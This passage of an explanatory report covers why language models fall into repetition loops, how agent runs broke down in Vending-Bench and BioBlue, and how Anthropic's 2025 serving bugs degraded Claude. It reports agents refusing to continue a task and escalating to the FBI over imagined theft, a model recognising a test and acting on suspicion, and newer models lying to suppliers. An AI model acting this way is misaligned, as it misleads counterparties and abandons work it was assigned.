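| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Number loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models, and models without reasoning training had them on fewer than 3% of items. Closed models looped less overall, with totals between 4.7% and 23.4%, but the comparison is not exact because they ran with their default settings while the open models shared a common one. The closed models date from 2025, and newer ones may loop less.

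These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that tend to cause loops. None of the same models looped on more than 10% of AIME problems from 2025. Pipis and colleagues measured far higher rates at temperature 0, probably in large part because the decoding settings differed.

Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. Their data may explain the discrepancy. In both Qwen families in the table, statement loops become rarer as models grow, but number loops do not. How much a model loops also depends heavily on how developers trained it, which would obscure the effect of size in a comparison across families. For example, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, built from Qwen3, looped on only 15.4% of items.

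### Meaning repeats before words do

A statement loop usually begins before the text repeats exactly. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states, the vectors that represent the text inside the model, over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups of similar ones. Before the wording began to repeat, the sentences were already cycling through the same few groups, which means the model was putting the same ideas into different words.

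The sentences just before a loop often announced another attempt, such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". The researchers compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones and found that words such as "but" and "wait" were unusually common at this stage and received unusually strong attention. They conclude that attention to these words drives the loop, but the comparison can't establish this, because a model stuck for another reason would probably also write "wait" more often.

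Number loops start differently, because some calculations produce a long run of repeating digits, such as the zeros in 0.0000, that soon fills the recent text. The model may have made no mistake up to that point.

Repetition of meaning was also the main problem in a less artificial task. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to review short stories on 14 criteria, with written reasoning before the final report. In 88.6% of the 4,007 failed responses, the model repeated a coherent unit such as a qualification, a quotation or an item in a list. Only 2.5% showed the older kind of breakdown, in which a model repeats individual tokens.

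About 96% of these loops occurred on three criteria, all of which involved listing examples. When Qwen3-8B and the unrelated Nemotron-8B both looped on the same story, they did so on the same criterion 90% of the time, compared with an expected 58%. The combination of story and question evidently has a strong influence on where a loop begins, so loops do not depend only on the model.

### Why is a loop so hard to leave?

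Once a loop has started, the model becomes more and more certain of the next token. Entropy measures uncertainty: H = −Σ p_i log₂(p_i), where p_i is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.08 bits. Duan and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply towards zero at the onset of both kinds of loop. The hidden states also stabilised, and after enough cycles the same word had almost the same internal representation each time it appeared.

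In both models the researchers examined, simple classifiers distinguished the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text with at least 99% accuracy. This shows that looping is a clearly distinct state, but the high accuracy is less surprising than it may seem, because hidden states reflect the preceding text and repeated text is easy to recognise. The same signal was much less accurate when the researchers used it to predict loops.

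Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention. Their models attended mainly to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones, with little attention in between. This works well in normal writing, where recent text is usually the most relevant. But in a loop, the recent text consists of repetitions, which make further repetition more likely. The original task either lies in the middle, where it gets little attention, or is outweighed by the repeated text. The observed attention fits this account, but the researchers did not change the attention pattern to see whether the loops would stop.

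Models may not always become more certain of repeating as a loop continues. In the graph task, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant through a loop when the training data contained no endless loops. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a walk that did nothing but loop, the probability rose towards 1 the longer a loop lasted. A few repetitive documents in pretraining might have a similar effect on a language model. But loops as long as those in the failed story reviews were much rarer in Liu and colleagues' training data, with 4 cases among 237,271 examples, so direct imitation of those examples is unlikely to have caused the failures.

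Liu and colleagues also measured how quickly loops became hard to escape. They looked at the least certain point in each cycle, where the model was most likely to do something else. In early cycles, the top token at that point had a median probability of 0.39, and 23 of 29 loops still had a genuine alternative. In late cycles, the probability was 0.92, and none of the 28 loops examined had one.

### The sampling software can seal the loop

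Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out the chance that a loop continues. If Q_j is the probability that the model completes the j-th further copy of the repeated text, the probability of at least m more copies is

P(m) = Q_1 × Q_2 × … × Q_m

Each Q is the product of the token probabilities in one copy. For a 20-token sentence where every token has a probability of 0.99, Q is about 0.82, and the chance of ten more copies is 13%. If each token's probability rises to 0.9999, the chance of ten more copies is 98%, and the chance of a hundred more is 82%.

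With ordinary random sampling, a model can always escape a loop. Many systems instead use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. If the threshold is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, the software discards every alternative. When this happens at every token, the loop continues until something outside the model stops it.

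Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, truncation removed every token that could have ended the repetition during the last ten repeats in 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Without truncation, this happened in none of them. Still, when Qwen3-4B wrote structured text such as tables and JSON, 59 of 360 outputs looped until the length limit with the default settings, and 53 did so without truncation at temperature 0.6. A tiny chance of escape may not be enough to end a loop within a few thousand tokens.

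Structured text is especially prone to loops. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% of structured tasks and no prose tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 16% of structured tasks and 7% of prose tasks. This matters for agents, which often write their tool calls in structured formats.

Developers can discourage loops with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A fixed penalty may not be enough, since the model's certainty can outgrow it. Penalties can also harm normal work. DRY, a popular method, reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations have to reuse the same expressions. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) also calls penalties an unreliable general solution. An evaluator who adds a penalty to prevent derailed runs may lower the model's score on runs that would have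 gone well without it.

### Repeated tool calls

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether agents repeat failed tool calls because they don't understand the error message. The study used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models chose among four actions, one of which was a call that would fail. They gave that call a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 afterwards, when the call and its error message were in the context.

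To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of it. In a programming task, the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but this effect was much weaker than their tendency to copy it. A repeated call is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't understand what went wrong.

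Deleting the failed call restored the context that had led to the mistake, and exact repeats became 2.6 times as common as with the usual record. Replacing the call with a description of the failure worked better, removing 76% of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and a large agent may make much better use of an error message.

### How a loop can end in unrelated text

Sometimes a model stops repeating itself and starts writing about an unrelated subject. In a published example, LLaMA-1 received a prompt full of the word "poem", repeated it a few more times and then began a passage about the United States in the 19th century, which soon began to loop too. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces such departures to the way models treat the first token of a text.

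In ordinary text, many attention heads give the first token far more weight than its content warrants. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention that the model doesn't need elsewhere, and earlier work found that sinks help models write fluently.

To create the sink, the model first has to identify the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token can attend only to itself. In LLaMA-2, this makes it stand out in the first attention layer, whose units normally favour tokens other than the current one. One or two "sink neurons" in an early layer then respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

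This method fails on a long run of identical tokens because attention takes a weighted average, and the average of many identical items is the same as a single item. Suppose ten other tokens come before the repeated one and all tokens get equal weight. After 1,000 repetitions, those ten tokens contribute only about 1% of the average, so the first layer's output for the latest copy is almost the same as if that token stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows.

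The sink neurons therefore respond to the repeated tokens as well. Attention concentrates on these tokens as if each one began a new text, which disrupts normal processing, and the model stops following the instruction. This would explain why the new text can be unrelated to the old, since the model's internal state is similar to its state at the start of a document.

The researchers tested the role of the sink neurons by ablating them, or setting their output to zero. This shrank the unusually large values for both the first token and the repeated ones in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce both effects. The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in LLaMA-3.

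The link from false sinks to unrelated text has less support. The researchers wrote a patch that stops the neurons from responding to any token after the first. In their published example, a patched model kept repeating the word "company" as instructed. The patch changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points. But the researchers give only a few examples and no overall success rate. Some words, including "dust", never created a sink in LLaMA-2. It is also unclear why the new text sometimes resembles training data. For example, after 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia-12b closely paraphrased a web page about 3D printing.

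Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found another way repetition can weaken its own influence. Immediately after a block of one repeated word, more copies made that word more likely to come next. In a new sentence after the block, the effect reversed once there were enough copies. For Qwen2.5-14B, the word's average probability in the new sentence was 0.22 after three copies and 0.07 after thirty. All 13 models showed some decline, which Wang does not attribute to attention sinks. The decline could make it easier for a model to move on once it has started a new sentence.

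### Does this happen in real agents?

There is no direct evidence that false attention sinks end natural loops in current agents. Yona and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on artificial repetitions of single tokens. An agent's loop more often repeats sentences or tool calls, which contain many different tokens, so the averaging argument, which relies on identical items, does not apply directly. The researchers also created sinks with pairs of different tokens that activate the same attention unit. This shows that exact repetition is not strictly necessary, but these pairs are still very different from a repeated paragraph.

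This mechanism is most likely to occur naturally in number loops, since a long row of zeros may well consist of identical tokens. Researchers could test this on an open model by replaying the end of such a loop with and without the sink neurons patched. If the unrelated text appeared only without the patch, that would greatly strengthen the case for this mechanism.

A loop can also end in unrelated text for simpler reasons, such as the software drawing an unlikely token or the scaffold inserting a message or removing part of the context. The model then continues from a context in which repetition has displaced much of the task. Readers may not be able to distinguish these explanations using the transcript alone, because all of them produce repetition followed by a change of subject.

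### What a loop shows about the model

Exact repetition over many cycles is good evidence that a model's internal state is locked, since several independent measurements show that the next token becomes nearly certain. The evidence is weaker when a model has only begun to repeat its ideas in different words, because models could still escape most of the loops in the story reviews at that stage.

A loop can also mean that the model is stuck and keeps generating text without finding a way forward. Loops are more common on hard problems and often follow failed attempts at self-correction, which supports this interpretation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that reached a similar view, that a model falls back on repetition when it can't identify a plausible continuation.

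But some loops begin after the model has solved the problem. Unlike the other models in the AIME tests, Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems. It often found the answer, presented it and then endlessly repeated phrases like "We'll produce answer in plain text." The cause may also lie in the input, since attackers can induce loops with specially designed prompts, according to research summarised in *LoopGuard* (2026).

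A loop is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill the task requires. In the problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B finally got stuck while looking for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It had already found all three sets and only had to count them and move on. When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B completed 25 story reviews that had previously failed, although 5 that had succeeded now failed. Turning off its written reasoning also got rid of the long loops but somewhat lowered the quality of its scores.

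Sometimes a looping model does lack the skill. When the training walks in the graph task never explored a wrong branch, raising the temperature made the loops much shorter, but the network still chose the correct branch no more often than chance. At temperature 0, both this network and the one with small persistent errors looped and failed more often than not. It became clear only at higher temperatures that the second network could nearly always reach the goal.

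## What happens when an agent's run breaks down?

A meltdown is a lasting breakdown of an agent's run into incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant action. The best-documented early cases come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The paper includes long extracts from the transcripts, and most of the bizarre outputs in them stem from a small mistake about a delivery.

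### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers and emails them its orders, and GPT-4o writes their replies. The main agent instructs a sub-agent to stock the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Sales depend on prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products. None of these jobs is difficult, so the test mainly measures whether a model can keep doing them for months.

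Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. At each step the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of the history, but it could also keep notes. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. When the model called no tool, the scaffold automatically replied, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The final score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

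Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. The one human who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked average daily sales and identified that it sold more at weekends. Its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. The same model in the same scaffold could evidently do the job, so a simple lack of skill doesn't explain the bad runs.

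### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run covered about 18 simulated days. The supplier's order confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and Sonnet assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, although they could arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because the goods were not there yet. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem.

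Sonnet's outputs instead treated the errors as a sign of a more serious problem. The table shows the run from that point. "Belief" here means a claim that the model's outputs treated as true.

| Message | Sonnet's output | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 190–193 | Searches for emergency contacts and emails an "Executive Team" | The goods have arrived, so a system failure must be blocking the restocking |
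| 245 | Announces that the business is closing | Ten days without sales will end the business |
| 311 | Complains about an unauthorised $2 charge | The business has closed, so the fee is no longer due |
| 359 | Reports a cyber financial crime to the FBI | Someone is stealing from a closed account |
| 391 | Refuses to continue the mission | The business is dead and the FBI has its assets |

In the transcript, the report to the FBI is a fairly ordinary response to Sonnet's belief that its account was still being charged after closure, although it seems to come from nowhere when read alone. A person who believed this might also complain and then go to the authorities. The faulty beliefs came earlier. Sonnet thought the goods had arrived when they had not, and that the simulation ended a run after ten days without sales, when the limit was ten days of unpaid fees. Its emails also cited the lack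 of any response as a reason to escalate, but the support team it was trying to reach did not exist.

The chain of beliefs explains the last part of the run less well. At message 411 Sonnet wrote an imitation of an FBI database entry, and at message 430 it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. There is no sign in the extracts that a new event prompted this. By then the recent context contained refusals alternating with the same automatic message, and Sonnet had already written that any further message would receive the same response. Its own refusals probably kept this stage going, much as in self-conditioning.

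Even then, Sonnet had not completely lost track of the simulation. Its imitation database entry listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still under attack, which matches a starting balance of $500 after twelve daily fees. Only tool calls advance the simulated clock, so it presumably stopped while Sonnet wrote its refusals. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty output.

This account is an interpretation of one transcript. Replaying the run from just before the failed restocking, with the goods already in storage, would test it directly.

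### The same mistake in other runs

Other runs provide some support. Backlund and Petersson report that most failures began with the same misreading of a delivery date, though what followed varied widely. In its second-shortest run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new site. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

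Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. By message 1,460 it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The total included $154 for 77 days of fees at $2 a day, so the model was still doing arithmetic correctly after its judgement had failed, as in Sonnet's run.

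The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini was much less dramatic. After the same mistake and a long search for someone who could help, the model started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not run. It repeatedly wrote that it would advance to the next day, but nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Around half were automatic reminders, which leaves roughly 650 failed outputs.

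Each of these outputs was on task when read alone, so the fault is obvious only from the missing tool results. o3-mini was reminded to use its tools, which its text suggests it was already trying to do, but the reminder left out that no valid call had arrived. A more specific error message might have ended the breakdown much sooner, though Backlund and Petersson did not test one.

The shared trigger suggests that the environment contributed to the breakdowns as well as the models, since the order confirmation gave a date but no time of day. The trigger does not explain why the breakdowns took different forms. The extracts come from a handful of runs, and Sonnet alone failed in two quite different ways, so they are not enough to show that each form is characteristic of its model.

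A run could stall even without financial pressure. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not increase. The model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### A run that recovered

Agents rarely recovered from these breakdowns, but one run of Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245 the model wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later it was writing pleas for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began to write about itself in the third person, as a listless agent in a story.

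In the story, the agent reluctantly checked its inbox at message 1,002. By message 1,081 it had noticed that an email about the delivery was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It asked the sub-agent to restock again, and this time the machine made some sales.

The model recovered by correcting its original false belief, which supports the idea that this belief had caused the breakdown. According to its narration, the model had already seen the email, so having the right information had not been enough. The story format may have helped, because a character in a story has to do something next, while a model that declares failure can keep declaring it. This is a guess from a single run. Backlund and Petersson give no recovery rate, so it is unclear how unusual this run was.

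### Did a full memory cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether breakdowns happened when the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day the memory filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that a growing context could not be the only explanation for the breakdowns.

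With only nine averages, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 but whose memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest scores are identical to the cent, so its figures may well come from one run instead of five.

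The higher figure would not show that a full memory causes breakdowns either. Both measures count simulated days, so a model that writes little each day will tend to fill its memory later and may also keep selling for more days. A better analysis would look at the order of events within each run.

The timing is more informative. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, and o3-mini's 34 days after. The memory had stopped growing by then, so its growth could not have been the immediate cause. Haiku's and Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped before their memory was full. But a full memory drops its oldest messages, and an agent may lose track of its orders that way long after day 51. The comparison doesn't rule this out, although the paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

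In a stronger test, Backlund and Petersson changed the memory size directly, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The model did worse with larger memories. But a larger memory also retains more old mistakes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. They also tested only one small model, with five runs at each setting, and results varied widely between runs.

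Agents with smaller memories did not use their note-taking tools noticeably more, though notes could in principle have made up for a short memory. Sonnet wrote long summaries of each day on its scratchpad but never read them.

### Sudden switches to a single objective

Vending-Bench has many interacting components, which makes it hard to isolate what went wrong. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) used much simpler simulations, in which the model only has to reply with one or two numbers. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps per model in each simulation. At every step the model received the rules, the full history and separate rewards for each objective.

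In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities, A and B, each close to its target. It could add to either one, and random changes pushed both up or down. Each addition earned a small reward, but if a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. When a quantity was too high, the model only had to wait.

In one run, GPT-4o mini did this correctly for about 40 steps. It then started adding to B at almost every step, although B was already above its target, and finished with B 227 units too high. In a more extreme run, the model's additions to B mostly rose by 5 each time from step 31 onward, from 15 to eventually 325. By the end, B was almost 11,000 units above its target, so a step that earned 325 points for the addition incurred about 110,000 in penalties.

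In another simulation, the model divided ten units between two goals at each step. Each goal had a running total, and further units earned less as the total grew:

reward = log(new total / old total) / log(1.01)

A separate penalty discouraged imbalance. In one run, Haiku split its units fairly evenly at first, then moved from 5–5 to 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1. From step 11 onwards, it gave all ten units to the first goal. At step 100, this raised that goal's total from 1,066 to 1,076 and earned about 0.9 points. Giving the units to the second goal would have earned 6.3, and the imbalance penalty had reached 460 points per step. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not eliminate the problem.

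These switches resemble a meltdown in that a model performs a task well and then settles into behaviour that defeats the task. But Haiku's took several steps, so not all of them were abrupt, and the models never changed the subject. The context window was far from full, so running out of space cannot have caused the switches.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the switches occurred. They aimed to describe types of failure, and their tables show selected runs. Some runs succeeded throughout, and both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near its target. The experiments show that these failures can happen in very simple tasks, but they provide no failure rate to compare with those of other models.

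### Runaway optimisation or a copied pattern?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers", systems that push one objective without limit and neglect everything else, and that the models did not simply become incoherent. They do not claim that this is the underlying mechanism, but offer several hypotheses. The first and simplest is that the model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions. It might also fall back on maximisation when it is uncertain, or training might have taught it to add rewards together in a way that favours extremes. Long repetition might also shift its internal state.

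The published runs fit this simpler explanation well. The additions of 15, 20 and 25 form an obvious number sequence, and so do the splits of 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10 in a run of GPT-4o mini. The sequence can't go any further after 0–10, and the model repeated that split until the end of the run.

In a third simulation, the model harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew after each harvest, up to a maximum of 20. GPT-4o mini repeatedly took 2, 3 and then 4 potatoes, and was still doing so at step 100 with the stock at its maximum. According to the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step and the stock would still have returned to 20. Its behaviour therefore fits a system copying its own pattern better than one maximising its harvest. Haiku, however, took too many potatoes, so the evidence against a runaway optimiser is mixed.

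Copying explains better why a pattern continues than why it starts, and it doesn't obviously explain why the models coped with one quantity but not with two. The models don't need the history to do these tasks, so copying could be tested directly by showing a model only the current state. If the switches then disappeared, that would strongly support copying.

### What newer models do better

The models in both studies are old, and current ones manage a much longer version of the vending task. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, describes this version in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run lasts a simulated year and usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

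Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a balance of $8,018 for the model, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, put Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484.

The more relevant improvement is in consistency. In the 2025 test, the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. According to Andon Labs, the best models in Vending-Bench 2 use tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. Part of this improvement may come from the new scaffold, which has better tools for notes and reminders, and from clearer instructions about scoring. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models under identical conditions.

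Andon Labs doesn't report how many runs derail, but the published averages can rule out some breakdowns. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of ±$1,074. If one of its five runs had ended near the starting balance of $500, the standard error of the average would have been at least $3,750, and the standard deviation would have been larger. So none of the five runs can have collapsed as early as Sonnet's shortest run. A breakdown late in the year would be harder to detect because the agent would keep most of the money it had already made.

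Not every recent model does well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of just $35 for Grok 4.3, while its successor, Grok 4.7, made $10,537. A low balance doesn't show that a model had a meltdown, since bad purchases could have the same effect. The top scores could also be much higher. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's result.

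Real vending machines have followed a similar course. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, describes how the first AI to run a vending machine in Anthropic's office gave goods away and hallucinated that it had a body. By the end of 2025, the best models could run such a machine at a profit.

### What persists

Andon Labs notes that models still misremember prices "all the time", but its main complaints about the latest models are about deliberate behaviour such as lying to suppliers. Misremembering a price now seems to cost an agent some money, whereas in earlier models a mistake about a delivery date could end the whole run.

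A mistaken view of the situation can still affect a run from beginning to end. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth in November, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test, remembered details of the original paper, and suspected that suppliers were fake and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. Its suspicions were partly right, because the test does include suppliers that cheat. Unlike Sonnet in 2025, Fable 5.2 kept trading and made a profit.

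In other long tests from 2026, agents still stopped early or got stuck. *BixBench3* (2026) gave agents computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study and had a language model label their failures. Retry loops were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as overall, and premature endings were twice as common. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one ended prematurely and none got into a retry loop. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the low scores, so these figures don't show how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded without a breakdown.

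Agents also still struggle to recover in some settings. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours to make a language model run faster on a server. In the 63 runs that produced no passing result, agents rarely went back to an earlier version of their work, and most stayed with one type of server software. This problem is much milder than a meltdown, but both involve persisting with an approach that isn't working.

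Newer models also have trouble with formatting, as o3-mini did. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes an experiment in which models searched for the best solution to numerical problems over 200 calls per run. The software fell back on a substitute 690 times in 12,000 calls to Qwen3.5, compared with 56 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11 for GPT-5-mini. The two main failures were output that the software could not parse and searches that stopped making progress. Searches stalled in 22 of the 180 runs. These failures are scattered, and a model that produces an unreadable answer on one call can still produce a good one on the next.

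Few tests run long enough to reveal a breakdown like Sonnet's. A slide from a talk by Petersson in May, transcribed by AI Engineer (2026), lists Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 at most. Andon Labs has since moved on to having AI agents invent and run real businesses. The example businesses on its *Make Me a Million-Bench* page have made between zero and four sales each, and all are losing money. With so few sales, these results reflect the difficulty of starting a business more than the agents' ability to stay coherent.

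## When is the fault in the software and not in the model?

In the vending-machine runs, the model misread a delivery date. Other breakdowns begin in the software that runs the model or passes it messages, and developers have confirmed several such cases by finding the faulty code. Software faults usually start and stop at particular times and affect particular servers or product versions, while a fault in the model should appear wherever the model runs.

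### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the faults affected different models on different platforms.

The routing error began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers answered short requests badly.

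The token corruption began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's chips made unsuitable tokens too likely. Thai or Chinese characters could then appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice that gives a 56.5-hour period for the trouble with Opus 4.1 and also mentions problems with tool calls. In an agent, a single malformed call may do more harm than a stray Thai word, because the scaffold may be unable to run the call.

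The third fault was in the code that picks the most likely tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities for different parts of the vocabulary are on different chips, and sorting them all is slow. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens without an exact sort.

In December 2024, Anthropic had already noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, 0.4012 rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step set the cut-off at 0.4012 and another compared the rounded value with it, the most probable token would fall below the cut-off and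 be dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when it rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A user's answer could therefore depend on how many other requests were processed with it.

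Losing the top token matters most when its probability is close to 100%. Suppose the top token is the right one and has a probability of 95%, while the runner-up has 3%. Without the top token, the remaining probabilities add up to 5%, so the runner-up's probability rises to 60% when they are rescaled to add up to 100%.

### Why the symptoms were hard to separate

From 26 August to 2 September, one Sonnet 4 user could have encountered the routing error, the token corruption and possibly the top-k bug, while another encountered none of them. With the top-k bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

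Anthropic's diagnosis changed during its investigation. *Model output quality* (2025), its incident log, listed two faults on 9 September and linked the later one to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, the log added Opus 3. In its final account, Anthropic confirmed the top-k bug only for Haiku 3.5. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as a precaution.

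Dates and platforms helped to distinguish the faults. The token corruption did not affect the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google sell through their cloud services. If Claude had learned in training to insert Thai words, customers of those services should have seen them too.

### How sticky routing can imitate a model in decline

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrongly configured server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. If this happened at message 60 of a coding session, the transcript would show 59 good messages followed by a lasting decline, and a reader would naturally suspect the growing context.

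Stickiness can also create a false trend across many sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that each message has a probability p of moving the session to a faulty server, and that the session then stays there. The share of sessions on a faulty server at message t is

1 − (1 − p)^t

If a software fault has a 0.1% chance of starting at each message and then persists for the rest of the session, it will have affected about 10% of sessions by message 100 and 39% by message 500. Average quality would fall steadily as sessions grew longer, even if length had no effect on the model.

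If a faulty server were the cause, each affected transcript would show a sudden drop in quality at a point unrelated to the length of the context or the difficulty of the work, and drops in unrelated sessions would involve the same servers. Replaying the context on another server would be a more direct test. Returning the original session to a good server might not repair it, because the bad answers would still be in its context.

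Stickiness also means that an average can understate the harm to some users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some had many.

### Why ordinary evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic checked new releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of users. It later wrote that these evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will miss a stray token if the model corrects it.

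A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark could easily have missed the routing error. On a 500-question test with a true score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. If misrouting had halved accuracy on the affected requests, the score would have fallen by only 0.3 points at first, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At 16%, it would have fallen by 6.4 points, but only a test run during that worst hour, through the same routing as users' requests, could have detected the drop. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

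Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which had seemed routine.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. A unit test of token selection would not depend on whether Claude recovered from its mistakes, but it might still have missed this bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes.

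### Nonsense from ChatGPT and Grok

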